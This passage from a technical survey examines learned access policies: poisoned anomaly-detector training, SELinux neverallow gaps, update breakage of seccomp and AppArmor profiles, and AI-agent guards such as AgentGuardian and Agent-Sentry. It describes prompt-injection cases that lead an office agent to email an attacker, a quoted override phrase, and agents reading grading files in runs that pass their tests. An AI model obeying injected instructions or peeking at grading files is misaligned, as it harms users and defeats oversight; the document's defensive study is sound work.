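The jump from 0% to 100% is impressive but probably overstates how well the method works. The test traffic contained fewer than 100 attack packets per server, from a handful of attacks on one kind of forum software, and Cretu and colleagues chose the value of *V* that gave the best detection. As the planted attack shows, the vote accepts an attack as normal if the intruder keeps it up throughout the recording.

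Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic, so that a site could remove an attack that another site had recognised. This restored detection to 100% when only one of the three servers had a contaminated model. The exchange fails if the attacker targets all the sites at once, and a dishonest participant could make others discard legitimate data.

*Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* reports a similar recovery with a different cleaning method. Poisoned training data reduced its detector's accuracy to 0.5 in most settings, and cleaning raised it to near or above its original value.

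### What carries over to access rules

The voting could apply to accesses instead of packets, with one slice per day or per machine. For a program that runs on many servers, comparing machines is probably more useful, because an intruder would have to break into most of them to win the vote. An access that only one machine made would stand out, although it might come from an unusual configuration.

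The error rates are less applicable to access policies. On www1, Anagram raised false alarms on 0.10% of about 775,000 packets, or about 775 alarms in 100 hours. Cretu and colleagues could accept this because they proposed sending suspicious packets to a heavily instrumented copy of the server, which would check whether each was an attack. An enforced policy has no second check, so each false alarm would block a legitimate access.

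Hofmeyr and colleagues distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour and did not want their database to contain every legal path. When a program runs out of disk space, for example, its error handling is legal but unusual, and they wanted it to raise an alarm. An access policy, by contrast, must permit the error handling, or the program may fail to report the problem. Like Hofmeyr's group, Cretu and colleagues set out to remove rare harmless data along with the attacks.

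Their settings would be far too strict for an access policy. A nightly log rotation occurs in one of every eight three-hour slices. If each micro-model accepted only behaviour from its own slice, seven out of eight would classify the rotation as abnormal, giving it a score of 0.875, and the method would discard it.

### Recording in an isolated copy

An administrator can install a fresh copy of the program on a test machine that outsiders cannot reach and record its behaviour there. This prevents attacks during training and avoids any back door that an intruder added to the old installation. It does not help if the program itself is malicious, since the fresh copy will behave the same way, or if someone later adds rules to allow actions that were denied on the live server.

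The drawback, as Hofmeyr and colleagues warned, is that an isolated recording may be incomplete, particularly for programs such as mail servers that communicate with the outside world. Recordings also vary between sites. They recorded `lpr` on the same operating system at MIT and at the University of New Mexico, and in one comparison the two databases had only 141 sequences in common, which was 40% of the New Mexico database and 29% of the MIT one. Sequences vary more than the set of files a program opens, so two access policies would probably overlap more, but a test machine is a third environment with its own differences.

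The isolated trace is still useful as a baseline. An administrator can accept the rules generated from it with some confidence, also record on the live server, and examine only the accesses that the test machine never produced.

### Human review

Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* says that an application asking for major security privileges may be compromised, and advises administrators to investigate it with intrusion detection tools. Walsh's 2011 slides, *What is SELinux trying to tell me?*, are more specific. They list requests that should raise suspicion when they come from a confined program:

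- loading a kernel module
- turning off SELinux's enforcing mode
- writing to general configuration files or to the password file
- changing the firewall rules
- sending mail, which the slides mark with several question marks

Few web servers have a good reason to load a kernel module, so a reviewer who sees that request should stop. Requests to send mail are harder to judge, because a forum legitimately sends messages to its members and an intruder may use the same server to send spam. According to the slides, the tools of the time did not distinguish well between an attack and an ordinary fault.

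Reviewers would do better to read the denial records than the rules audit2allow generates, because the records may show details that the rules omit, such as a request coming from a shell at 3 a.m.

The participants in Schreuders and colleagues' study did badly as reviewers, but they were answering a long series of prompts about an unfamiliar program. A short list of accesses that differ from a baseline would be easier to judge, although nobody seems to have tested this for access policies.

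### Frequency thresholds

Another remedy is to discard accesses that occur too rarely, an idea long used in anomaly detectors. Tandon and Chan, in *On the Learning of System Call Attributes for Host-based Anomaly Detection*, describe t-stide, a variant of sequence matching that leaves rare sequences out of its database of normal behaviour.

Suppose a server's log covers one year, and a tool writes a rule only for accesses that occurred on at least two different days.

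| Access in the log | Days on which it occurred | Legitimate? | Result of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program reads its session files | 365 | Yes | Permitted |
| The yearly certificate renewal reads `keys/host.key` | 1 | Yes | Blocked |
| An intruder reads `/etc/shadow` | 1 | No | Blocked |
| A back door contacts the intruder's computer | 365 | No | Permitted |

The threshold removes both the one-off attack and the yearly renewal. Each was recorded once, so no threshold on the count can separate them. Recording for two years would raise the renewal's count to two, but an intruder who returned once would have the same count. The threshold also does not exclude the back door.

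Counting days is at least better than counting records, because an attack program can generate thousands of records in a minute. A threshold on records would let the attack through and still block the renewal.

The Good–Turing method can estimate how many more ordinary accesses a policy would fail to cover if a tool applied a threshold. In the earlier trace of 10,000 accesses, 60 kinds appeared once, so a policy copied from the whole trace would fail to cover about 0.6% of future accesses. If the tool drops those 60 kinds, the policy also fails whenever one of them returns. The method estimates how often that happens by counting the records whose kind would appear exactly once in the rest of the trace if that record were removed. If another 40 kinds appeared twice, their 80 records meet this condition, which is 0.8% of the trace. The share of uncovered accesses therefore rises from 0.6% to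 about 1.4%.

A frequency threshold is more useful for sorting accesses than for deciding which to allow. The tool could write rules for the frequent accesses and show the rare ones to the administrator, who knows that certificates need renewing and that the program has no reason to access `/etc/shadow`.

### SELinux's neverallow rules

Some accesses are wrong however often they appear, and an owner can rule them out before any recording starts. In SELinux, a neverallow statement names accesses that no allow rule may grant. Grepl (2016), in *selinux-policy build never checks assertions*, a Fedora bug report, gives an example in which a local module contains the equivalent of this rule:

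`allow httpd_t shadow_t:file { getattr open read };`

If an intruder in Apache's domain read the password file in recording mode, audit2allow would write a rule letting Apache read that file. The main policy has a neverallow statement against this rule, so checking it against the policy reports a violation, regardless of how the rule came about or how many denials preceded it.

However, the policy compiler checks neverallow statements while building the policy, and the kernel does not enforce them. On many systems, the compiler skips the check for modules that administrators add. If the `expand-check` setting is 0, a module that breaks a neverallow statement loads and its rule takes effect. Packt's *Ensuring an SELinux rule is never allowed* demonstrates that SELinux refuses to load such a module when the setting is 1.

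Around 2008, Fedora stopped running the check when loading policy because it was slow, and intended to run it when building the distribution's policy instead. According to Grepl's report, a 2012 change silently disabled the build-time check too. Apparently nothing enforced the statements until a developer noticed more than two years later. A trial run on a reduced policy immediately found a violation.

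In March 2016 Fedora's developers turned on `expand-check` in their development version. Smalley objected that users probably had audit2allow modules that broke neverallow statements, since nothing had ever prevented this. On such a machine every later policy change would fail, and the package manager would report a policy update as installed while the old policy stayed in force. Walsh wrote that the change could break things for people who used audit2allow, "But then again maybe it should". Grepl also favoured keeping it, because the policy has few neverallow statements and each exists for a reason. The developers reversed the change in August 2016 after finding no solution to the update problem. They apparently tried again in 2018, and a Fedora update that June disabled the check.

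Smalley, an experienced SELinux developer, thought it "not unlikely" that ordinary users had loaded learned rules granting permissions that the policy's developers meant nobody to have. Most of these rules probably came from wrong labels and users accepting rules carelessly rather than from attacks, but the same carelessness would let an attacker's request through.

Red Hat Enterprise Linux behaved the same way. Nall (2019), in *neverallow rules*, found that version 7.6 accepted modules that conflicted with neverallow statements unless `expand-check` was on. In 2023 Métrich, in *"neverallow" rules seem to not be taken into account*, tried to use a neverallow statement on version 8 to stop other programs from suspending a security service. The module loaded without a warning, Métrich could still suspend the service, and the system hung. The developers replied that this was expected. An older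 Debian manual page instead lists the check as on by default, so administrators have to look at their own system's setting.

On Fedora in 2016, turning on the check added about 0.3 seconds to a command that took just over 5. On Nall's system, it increased the time to install a trivial module from about 0.3 seconds to about 14. These delays matter little on a server where an administrator loads learned rules a few times a year. A new server also has no old modules to cause the failures that Smalley described, but other vendors' modules can cause them. Fedora's developers found this when the check broke the container software Docker.

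Other tools allow similar limits. An owner can write refusals at the top of a Systrace policy before training, and no learned rule will override them. Grsecurity's protected paths are weaker, because if an intruder uses a program to open a protected file during training, the learned policy permits that access.

A limit of this kind protects only what its author thought of. A neverallow statement for the password file does not protect `/srv/app/db.conf`, which holds a secret that matters just as much to the owner. If the web server needs the database password in that file to work, nobody can forbid it to read the file. The intruder's access and the legitimate access then produce the same rule, and the owner can limit the damage only by changing the program, for example by moving the database work into a separate process.

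## Learned profiles after a software update

A training run records one build of a program, running with particular versions of the C library and the kernel, on one type of processor and with one distribution's file layout. An update can change any of these, and an enforced profile then blocks accesses that are legitimate but new. No earlier training run could have included them, however long it lasted. (An operator who replaces the model behind an AI agent faces a similar problem.)

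### What an update can change

A program's system calls can change even if its source code does not, because it makes most of them through library functions. Sourceware's *Seccomp implications for glibc wrapper function changes* reproduces text for the Linux manual warning that one function may make different calls on different processor architectures and under different versions of glibc, the C library on most Linux systems. For example, glibc's function for opening files made the `open` call before version 2.26 and has made `openat` since. If a filter learned under an older version permits only `open`, the program cannot open files after the library update.

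| What changes | Example | What the old profile lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A file's location | Samba's helper programs end up in `/usr/lib/samba/samba` instead of `/usr/lib/samba` | Rules for the new paths |
| The library's choice of call | glibc opens files with `openat` instead of `open` | The new call |
| The program's helpers | Samba 4.16 starts a new program, `samba-dcerpcd` | Permission to start it, and a profile for it |
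| The kernel interface | Linux gains `clone3`, which receives its options in a memory structure | Any way to check those options |

When an update moves a file, SELinux's labels help only if the new location has the same default type. An update can also make an access unnecessary, and the old rule then stays in the policy unnoticed.

### Docker's filter and the C library

By default, Docker confines its containers with a seccomp filter that lists the system calls they may make. Docker's developers maintain this list for all containers, so the profile is not learned. C library updates broke it twice within about a year.

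Around the end of 2020, a development version of glibc began to check file permissions with a new system call, `faccessat2`. Docker's filter did not list the call, so containers got the error "operation not permitted". glibc switches to an older method only when it gets the error "function not implemented", which kernels without `faccessat2` return. It therefore treated the filter's refusal as the result of the permission check. In a test described on Red Hat Bugzilla, a shell in a Fedora container wrongly reported that `/tmp` was not readable. According to another Bugzilla report, the change broke Fedora's development version inside Docker and the automated tests of the virtualisation library libvirt.

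Docker's developers added the call to the list, but this did not help on hosts with an old version of libseccomp, the library that translates system call names into numbers, because it did not recognise the new name. The developers of runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, found a more general fix. According to a discussion on GitHub, runc now returns "not implemented" for any call numbered higher than every call in the filter. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in the order they were introduced, so the filter's author probably did not know about such a call.

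This fix did not cover `clone3`, a newer call that creates processes and threads, because its number is lower than that of `faccessat2`. Once the filter listed `faccessat2`, runc treated the missing `clone3` as a deliberate refusal and returned "operation not permitted". In 2021 glibc began to create threads with `clone3`, falling back to the older `clone` only after "not implemented", and programs in containers could no longer start threads. A comment on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, gives runc's handling of `clone3` as the probable cause. In *docker blocks clone3 syscall*, dimstar reported that openSUSE's automated tests passed with the build of 16 September 2021 and failed with the next day's. In Pagure's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*, the clock-setting program chronyd stopped with the message "pthread_create() failed", and the host's log identified the refused call only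 as number 435.

Docker 20.10.10 solved the problem with a rule that returns "not implemented" for `clone3`. GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* explains that the developers did not simply permit the call because Docker's filter checks the options that a program passes to `clone`, and seccomp cannot read the memory structure that holds the options for `clone3`. The new error makes glibc fall back to `clone`, which the filter can check. Before the fix, some users ran their containers without any filter. The problem lasted longer on old hosts. In *Docker images based on Ubuntu 22.04 cannot be started*, Tom describes the same failure on Debian 10, and one reply suggests turning off the default filter for all containers.

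A filter learned before the update would have failed in the same way, since its trace would have contained `clone` but not `clone3`. Learned filters probably fail more often than Docker's, because they list far fewer calls. For instance, Docker's list already included `openat` when glibc switched to it. A participant in a related GitHub discussion wanted each profile to state the newest system call that existed when its author wrote it. A learning tool could easily record this, and the filter could then return "not implemented" for anything newer.

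### Samba's new helper programs

The AppArmor project and Linux distributions supply ready-made profiles for the file-sharing server Samba. Samba 4.16 moved some services into a separate program, `samba-dcerpcd`, which the main server, smbd, starts when needed. The smbd profile had no rule for starting this program, so AppArmor blocked it from starting.

Kuznetsov (2022) reported the failure on openSUSE on 11 April 2022 in *After last updates samba did not work*. The server's status was "ready to serve connections", and a developer closed the report as invalid because everything seemed normal. Kuznetsov reopened it and explained that clients could not connect. openSUSE's automated tests had been failing since the build of 7 April, but according to openSUSE's *Samba 4.16 update*, the testers first suspected that the test was out of date.

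The repair, in openSUSE's *Accepting request 970238 from security:apparmor* (2022), came on 13 April. It added four profiles for the new helpers and this line to the smbd profile:

`/usr/lib*/samba/samba-dcerpcd Px -> samba-dcerpcd,`

The line lets smbd start the helper under the helper's own profile. The pattern covers `/usr/lib` and `/usr/lib64`, but not the path in Arch Linux's package, which put the file one directory deeper. On Arch, Farmer (2022), in *[apparmor] new profiles needed for samba-4.16* found that clients got no list of shares, though another user could still open a share by typing its full name. Arch received a working profile only in August, three months after Farmer's report. On openSUSE, Niederwanger, in *After last updates samba did not work*, found that after the repair the list was still empty on machines with ARM processors, while the same procedure worked on Intel-compatible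 ones.

Samba's developers have repeatedly added helper programs. Version 4.15 introduced one for print jobs, and Boltz (2021) wrote a profile for it in *add-samba-bgqd.diff*. In 2024 the new `rpcd_witness` in version 4.20 was denied access because the profiles written two years earlier listed the helpers by name. Power called every function of the new service, watched the log for further denials and found none (*samba 4.20.1 gives DENIED in audit.log*). The shipped profile is therefore partly learned, from a small training run. A pattern such as `rpcd_*` would have prevented the 2024 failure with little added risk, since normally only root can add programs to that directory.

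An administrator who had trained a profile for smbd in March 2022 would have had the same breakage in April, because no trace of version 4.15 could contain a program that did not yet exist. Bug trackers seem to lack such cases, probably because a learned profile belongs to one machine. Ubuntu asks people to report faults in a profile against the package that ships it, and leaves changes for unusual configurations to the administrator.

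### How much behaviour changes between versions

Lefeuvre and colleagues compiled an old version of Nginx against glibc releases from 2003 and 2020. It used 48 system calls with the older library and 51 with the newer one, of which they counted 8 as new, excluding those caused by the move from 32-bit to 64-bit processors. In a separate comparison, releases of Nginx, Apache and Redis from 2005–2010 and from 2021 used roughly the same number of calls. They conclude that supporting a program on a new operating system is a one-time effort. These figures are less reassuring for an access policy learned before the update, because blocking any one of the 8 new calls could have stopped the server, and a program can change which calls it makes even if the total stays about the same.

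Security patches seem to change very little. In *Post–Patch Retraining for Host–Based Anomaly Detection*, Locasto, Cretu and colleagues read 11 patches without running the patched programs. They counted changes to the order in which the code runs and to the data it passes around. Ten patches made at most 10 changes to the order and 12 to the data, while the eleventh, for Samba, made 99 and 39.

In *Automatically Adapting a Trained Anomaly Detector to Software Patches*, Li, Gao and Reiter trained an anomaly detector on four programs before and after a security patch. The detector learns an execution graph, which contains the places in the code that led to system calls during training and the order in which the program reached them. The paper also presents an algorithm that converts the old graph into one for the patched program by comparing the two compiled versions, without new training.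 The table gives the number of places in each graph.

| Program | Old version, trained | Patched version, trained | Patched version, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| tar | 478 | 478 | 478 |
| ncompress | 151 | 151 | 154 |
| ProFTPD | 775 | 776 | 781 |
| unzip | 374 | 377 | 424 |

The ncompress patch added a check that prints an error message when someone supplies a malicious file. Training never triggered the message, so it appears in the converted graph but not in the retrained one. For unzip, the algorithm had to rely more on code analysis, which made the graph larger than necessary. An access policy is less sensitive to code changes than an execution graph, because new code often makes calls that the policy already permits. Most security patches would therefore probably not break a learned access policy. New releases with new features are riskier, and the Docker and Samba failures first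 appeared in distributions that adopt such releases quickly.

### Recording again

The simplest way to update a learned profile is to repeat the training run for every release. Locasto and colleagues object that this can delay a security patch by hours or days and mostly relearns behaviour that has not changed. They also warn that a patient attacker can train a continuously learning detector to accept malicious behaviour. If the new recording is made on a live server, an attack during that time can add its own accesses to the policy. Retraining also drops rarely used accesses, such as those for a yearly certificate renewal, unless the administrator triggers them again. Merging the old and new traces keeps those accesses, but also keeps every permission that the update made unnecessary.

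An administrator can avoid much of this by running the same tests on the old and new versions and adding only the differences to the existing profile. Gaps in the tests affect both runs equally, so an access that appears only in the second run probably comes from the update. The list of differences should be short enough to read, and an unexpected entry, such as a network connection by a program that resizes images, needs an explanation before anyone permits it. The comparison still misses new code that the tests do not reach, as with the ncompress message.

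Software companies can automate the recording in a build pipeline, the system that compiles and tests each release. The Security Profiles Operator does this for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. According to Kubernetes' *Having fun with seccomp profiles on the edge* (2023), recording usually involves integrating the operator into such a pipeline, but developers can record a seccomp profile separately with the `spoc record` command. The operator also copies finished profiles to the machines that need them, as Red Hat's *Security Profiles Operator* explains for seccomp and SELinux. An older feature list in Kubernetes' *Security Profiles Operator* shows automatic generation as complete for seccomp, unfinished for SELinux and absent for AppArmor.

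Recording a profile in a pipeline, like recording it on an isolated test machine, keeps outside attackers away but not malicious code in the release itself. The pipeline also produces each profile together with the build it describes. The profile covers only what the tests exercise, so a team should add certificate renewals and year-end jobs to the tests, which will then run them for every release. The pipeline's machines need the same processor type, kernel and libraries as the live machines.

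### Recording mode after an update

An administrator can instead switch a profile to recording mode after each update and return to enforcement once no new violations are logged. This keeps the service running but suspends the profile's protection, often for longer than intended. Arch users found that Samba worked again with smbd in complain mode. The recommended solution in the Manjaro forum thread *Samba and apparmor problems* puts six Samba profiles into complain mode without mentioning a return to enforcement, and a user reports that the setting survives a restart.

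Ubuntu leaves the profiles for Samba's two main servers in complain mode by default, according to Ubuntu's *Samba AppArmor profile*. These profiles therefore cannot break Samba after an update, but they do not restrict an intruder either.

### Profiles kept with the package

If a distribution ships the profile, one maintainer can repair it for everybody. openSUSE did this within a week for Samba 4.16. The profile can still stop matching the program when different people maintain them. On Ubuntu, Samba's startup procedure used to run a script that added the shared directories listed in the configuration to the profile. A packaging change dropped that step, according to Launchpad's *samba smbd.service is missing ExecStartPre for update-apparmor-samba-profile*. A profile update can also break a program that has not changed. klo reports in *Apparmor* that a new profile in a 2024 update stopped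 some Flatpak desktop applications from saving files.

Local changes can also stop an update from replacing an outdated profile. openSUSE marks its AppArmor profiles as configuration files that an update must not overwrite if the administrator has edited them. If someone has extended a shipped profile with aa-logprof, the update therefore keeps the old version and puts the maintainer's fix in a separate file. The same problem occurred with a system-call filter in Arch Linux's *faccessat2 still blocked* (2022), where the package already permitted the call but the user had probably not merged the new file. To avoid this, learned rules can go in a separate directory from which AppArmor's shipped profiles read local additions. Rules stored there survive an update and don't prevent the shipped profile from being replaced.

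### Promises in the source code

OpenBSD's pledge is a system call that a developer adds to a program to name the kinds of operation the program will need from then on, such as `stdio` for ordinary input and output, `rpath` for reading files or `dns` for looking up computer names. The kernel kills the program if it attempts anything else. A related call, unveil, lists the paths the program may use. A program can give up more permissions as it runs, so it can open its files first and then lose the right to open others, which a learned profile cannot express.

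According to isopenbsdsecu.re's *Pledge*, Theo de Raadt proposed OpenBSD's `pledge` system call in July 2015 under the name `tame`. He objected to Linux's programmable filters with the words "So you need to write a program to observe your program". OpenBSD developers noted in their slides that the `file` command, which identifies file types, had needed a 300-line Systrace sandbox.

Pledge handles updates better because a developer who adds a feature can change the promise in the same edit, and because the promise names a purpose instead of individual system calls. If the C library starts opening files with a different call, `rpath` still covers it, as long as the kernel developers assign the new call to that promise. OpenBSD can ensure this because one project develops the kernel, the C library and the basic programs together. For example, *7.9-beta* removed an exception that had let programs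 open certain files without promising `rpath` or `wpath`. *A quick look at __pledge_open(2)* (2026) describes the system call that OpenBSD added for its C library at the same time, so that library functions could still open those files. On Linux, separate groups develop the kernel, glibc and Docker, and the `clone3` failure arose from the interaction of their software.

*A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils* (Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari, 2026) tracked the use of pledge and unveil through 19 OpenBSD releases. Adoption grew roughly linearly, and the paper concludes that such sandboxing is less troublesome than the literature often suggests. This is good evidence that developers can write these rules for a whole operating system, but OpenBSD's leader wanted them to, and the study measured adoption rather than breakage.

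Writing the rules also makes developers examine what a program does. For example, `patch`, which applies changes to source code, used to run the text editor `ed`, which can start other commands. Ted Unangst, writing as tedu (2015), thought a Systrace policy would have permitted this, since people let programs do whatever they normally did. A developer adding a pledge has to decide whether `patch` should be able to start other programs.

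A promise has to cover every configuration the program's developers support, so it is often broader than a profile learned on one machine. A promise also does not protect against a developer who wants the program to misbehave.

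## Systems that learn access policies from agent tool calls

An OpenBSD developer can write a pledge for `patch` because its source code limits what it can do. An AI agent's behaviour isn't limited by source code in this way. The agent consists of a large language model, a set of tools and an ordinary program that connects them. The program sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. When the model replies with a tool call, the program runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. The tools are known in advance, but the model chooses each step after seeing the earlier results, so nobody can work out from the code which files the agent will read or whom it will email.

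Suppose a user asks an office agent to send the March report to Anna. The trace contains the request and these calls:

| Order | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_files` | `March report` | `reports/march.pdf` |
| 2 | `get_contacts` | `Anna` | `anna@example.com` |
| 3 | `send_email` | `anna@example.com`, `reports/march.pdf` | Sent |

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such records, also covers the documents an agent retrieves, its use of stored memory and its messages to other agents.

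An agent's trace, unlike a Unix trace, includes the request that led to the accesses, so a reviewer can compare each call with what the user wanted. But the trace can omit many of the accesses, because a call that runs a shell command is one entry, however many files the command opens. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records the system calls and network traffic of every process an agent starts, because the agent's own record contains only what the agent reports about itself. Among runs that passed all their tests, the tool found unrelated activity in 18% and reads of the files used for grading in 7%.

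Researchers usually derive agent policies from task descriptions, organisational rules and user preferences, which Zhou and Zhang (2026) list as the main sources in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Two research systems, AgentGuardian and Agent-Sentry, use records of earlier runs instead.

### AgentGuardian's pipeline

AgentGuardian, which Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) present in *AGENTGUARDIAN*, begins with a training run that they call staging. Users give the agent valid inputs, and Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens meanwhile. An administrator can remove rare inputs by hand or with a frequency threshold. The system then generates the policy in five steps:

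1. It draws a graph of tool orders. One tool may follow another if it did so directly in at least one staging run.
2. It converts each tool call into a list of 150 numbers. Of these, 64 represent the tool's input, and most of the others represent the model's stated reasoning, the type of tool and the result. Six are measurements, such as the time of day and the length of the text.
3. It groups calls whose lists are similar, and may merge related groups. For a travel agent, "New York", "Washington" and "Chicago" could become "Cities in the USA".
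4. For each group, it turns the smallest and largest recorded measurements into a permitted range.
5. It turns the text inputs into regular expressions based on their shared beginnings and endings. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then merges these drafts into a shorter list.

In enforcing mode, a call must fit the graph, and its text and measurements must both fit the rule for at least one group. If a call fails either check, AgentGuardian raises an alert and tells the model to stop, or ends the run in serious cases.

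Each agent gets its own policy for each tool, so an IT agent that reads system settings doesn't widen the file access of an agent that reads office documents. Audit2allow doesn't separate two programs that share a domain, as the logging server and the shell did.

In a published example of the graph, a research agent lists the files in a folder, reads some of them and then searches the web. It may read files repeatedly, with no stated maximum. A graph like this can stop an injected instruction that requires calling tools in an unusual order, but it gives less protection when the attack follows the usual order. An assistant that attaches documents to meeting reminders already reads files and then sends email, so only the rules for file names and addresses could stop it from sending a private file to an attacker.

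### The test with 20 violating cases

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications. Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and emails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses computer faults. For each application, they generated 100 legitimate inputs and used 60 for staging. They tested on the other 40 plus 10 violating inputs.

| | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
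| Violating cases caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Legitimate runs wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Legitimate runs that failed through a model error | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

Twenty cases are too few to estimate AgentGuardian's detection rate precisely. A result of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Some of the violations were also easy to recognise. Two published examples for Knowledge Assistant contain the invalid email addresses `gracewilson@@mail` and `isabellahughes.mailc`. An attacker trying to receive stolen documents would supply a working address. The legitimate inputs included a Gmail address, so the learned pattern may well accept an attacker's Gmail address too. The examples for IT Support are more realistic. In one, the user complains of a slow computer and then asks the agent to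 run a command that lists all users on the network. In all the published examples the violation is in the user's own input, so they don't show how the policy handles instructions hidden in a file that the agent reads.

Abaev and colleagues allowed twice the learned limits, but half of the wrong rejections still involved inputs up to five times longer than expected or processing that took up to ten times longer. The other half, 5% of the legitimate runs, called tools in an order that staging had not recorded. That 5% directly measures incomplete coverage and is probably too low, because the test inputs came from the same generator as the staging inputs and real users would vary more.

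In the six runs that failed because of a model error, GPT-4.1, the model behind the agents, invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools. AgentGuardian flagged all six. Abaev and colleagues count them separately because the policy did not cause the errors. This is reasonable, but from a user's point of view, AgentGuardian flagged 14 of 80 legitimate requests (17.5%). With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the number of these failures rose from 4 to 24 for Knowledge Assistant and from 2 to 13 for IT Support. Abaev and colleagues found that a weaker model's planning errors also enter the staging traces and lower the quality of the policy. An operator who changes the model may therefore need to repeat the staging.

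### What the sample policy permits

Abaev and colleagues print the policy for the research agent's file-reading tool. It permits paths that match this regular expression:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The first matches text files in the folder `Cars`, and the second matches text files in `AI` whose names begin with `ai-` and end with `-2025`. The third, `[^\s]*`, matches any sequence of characters without spaces, so the other two are redundant.

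Abaev and colleagues say the expression limits the agent to text files in the two folders, but as printed it accepts every path that begins with `./`, ends with `.txt` and contains no spaces. That includes `./../../private/passwords.txt`, which lies outside the agent's folder. The third alternative probably came from a staging run that read a text file directly in the working folder. In AppArmor, `*` does not match a slash, so the equivalent rule would have covered only that folder. Using `[^\s/]*` in the expression would have had the same effect.

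The printed expression would also accept most invented file names, so something else must have caught the model's errors in Knowledge Assistant, such as a different rule or a stricter version of this one.

The same policy allows the tool to run only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33. Abaev and colleagues call these normal working hours, but the system derived them from the earliest and latest recorded calls, so they reflect when people used the agent during staging. That may have little to do with when its owner would allow it to read files. A user who asked for a summary at 20:26 would break the rule, as would every run of a nightly job, but an attacker could comply with it by acting during the day.

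The policy also limits processing to about 9.8 seconds. That figure partly depends on how fast the model responds, so slower responses from the model's provider could cause denials even if the agent behaved exactly as it did in staging. None of the four Unix tools turns the time or duration of an access into a rule.

### More runs and narrower patterns

Abaev and colleagues generated policies from 10, 30 and all 60 staging runs. With 10 runs, the expression for the file-writing tool accepted practically any text, while the expressions from all 60 were far more restrictive. They considered testing the policies from fewer runs on the remaining inputs but found this pointless, because the expressions from 10 runs matched everything.

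If Systrace's automatic mode is trained too briefly, its policy blocks something the program needs, and a user complains. AgentGuardian's text patterns instead permit nearly everything when the staging phase is too short, so users have no reason to complain. These patterns become narrower with more runs, but AgentGuardian's graph of tool orders and its numeric ranges can only grow, as a Systrace policy does.

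The additional runs did not rule out the broad pattern. An expression that covers all 60 runs also covers any 10 of them, so the narrower expressions would have fitted the smaller sample too. The generator produced narrower expressions when it had more examples. Abaev and colleagues illustrate this effect with a single tool and don't measure how broad the patterns are, so an operator would have to read the expressions rather than trust the number of runs.

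Larger samples do not solve the problem of free text. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that a regular expression cannot reliably distinguish a harmless sentence from a hostile instruction, and that filters for phrases such as "forget previous instructions" do not stop modern attacks.

### Agent-Sentry and the source of each argument

An agent can make the same tool call for the user or for an attacker. In one test environment, some users ask an office agent to email lily.white@gmail.com. In other runs, a user asks it to delete a calendar event, and a prompt injection contains an instruction to email the same address. An allowlist that includes the address lets the attack succeed, and one that omits it blocks the legitimate emails. The same problem arose with a web server's database password, because the server's own access and an intruder's access led to the same rule.

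Agent-Sentry (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by recording *argument provenance*, meaning where each value in a tool call came from. It asks the agent's model to name a source for every argument, such as the user's request or the result of an earlier call, and to state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these extra fields before the tool runs.

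Somebody first sorts the tools into classes. A contact list is a trusted source, but incoming email is untrusted because outsiders write it. Sending or deleting a message is an action. Agent-Sentry lets the agent read freely and checks each action in up to three layers:

1. A classifier estimates the chance that the action is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the action below 0.33 and blocks it from 0.66 upwards. Anything between goes to the second layer.
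2. An allowlist contains values that legitimate runs used for arguments such as recipients and account numbers. The layer allows the action if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources. Otherwise it passes the action on.
3. A language model acts as a judge. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the sources of its arguments and short excerpts from any untrusted content that supplied them, and it decides whether to allow the call.

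In the calendar example, the address came from a tool result rather than the user's request. The first layer reaches no decision, and the second passes the call to the judge even though the address is on its list. The judge blocks the call because the user never asked for an email.

Sequeira and colleagues also built a version of the first layer that uses no machine learning. It combines 11 handwritten checks, such as whether the user's request contains the recipient's address word for word. A search through earlier traces finds combinations of check results that occurred only in legitimate calls, only in attacks, or in both. If no known combination applies, this version allows the call, which reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

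Agent-Sentry learns from attacks as well as from normal use. Sequeira and colleagues ran agents on data with planted instructions, kept the runs in which the attack succeeded, and labelled the calls that carried it out. This gives the classifier examples of forbidden behaviour, which the logs of AppArmor and grsecurity lack. To train it for a new agent, an operator would have to stage such attacks, and the examples would cover only the kinds of attack that somebody had thought of.

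The provenance record also depends partly on what the agent reports. The model that reports the sources also reads the attacker's text, so an injected instruction may influence its report. Agent-Sentry checks whether a value supposedly copied from a trusted source appears there, and whether it appears in earlier untrusted results. These checks are weaker for values that the model has rewritten or combined. Sequeira and colleagues say that the checks reduce but do not eliminate the dependence on the model. Systrace had a related weakness, since the monitored program could change the file name that the monitor was reading.

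Sequeira and colleagues do not expect the judge to reliably catch an attack in which a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file and an attacker has replaced that file with a convincing invoice. The attacker's account number is exactly where a legitimate one would be.

### Agent-Sentry's results

AgentDojo and AgentDyn are collections of tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. Sequeira and colleagues ran agents for seven uses, including banking, travel and shopping, on these tasks and kept 126 legitimate runs and 544 attacks. They considered this too little to train on, so they had a language model write 757 more user tasks and 3,734 rewordings, and combined these with the existing attack tasks. The new collection has 5,380 traces, 3,299 legitimate and 2,081 from successful attacks.

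Each cell gives the share of legitimate runs allowed, followed by the share of attacks blocked.

| Training data | Test data | With the trained classifier | With the handwritten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths of the new traces | The remaining fifth | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
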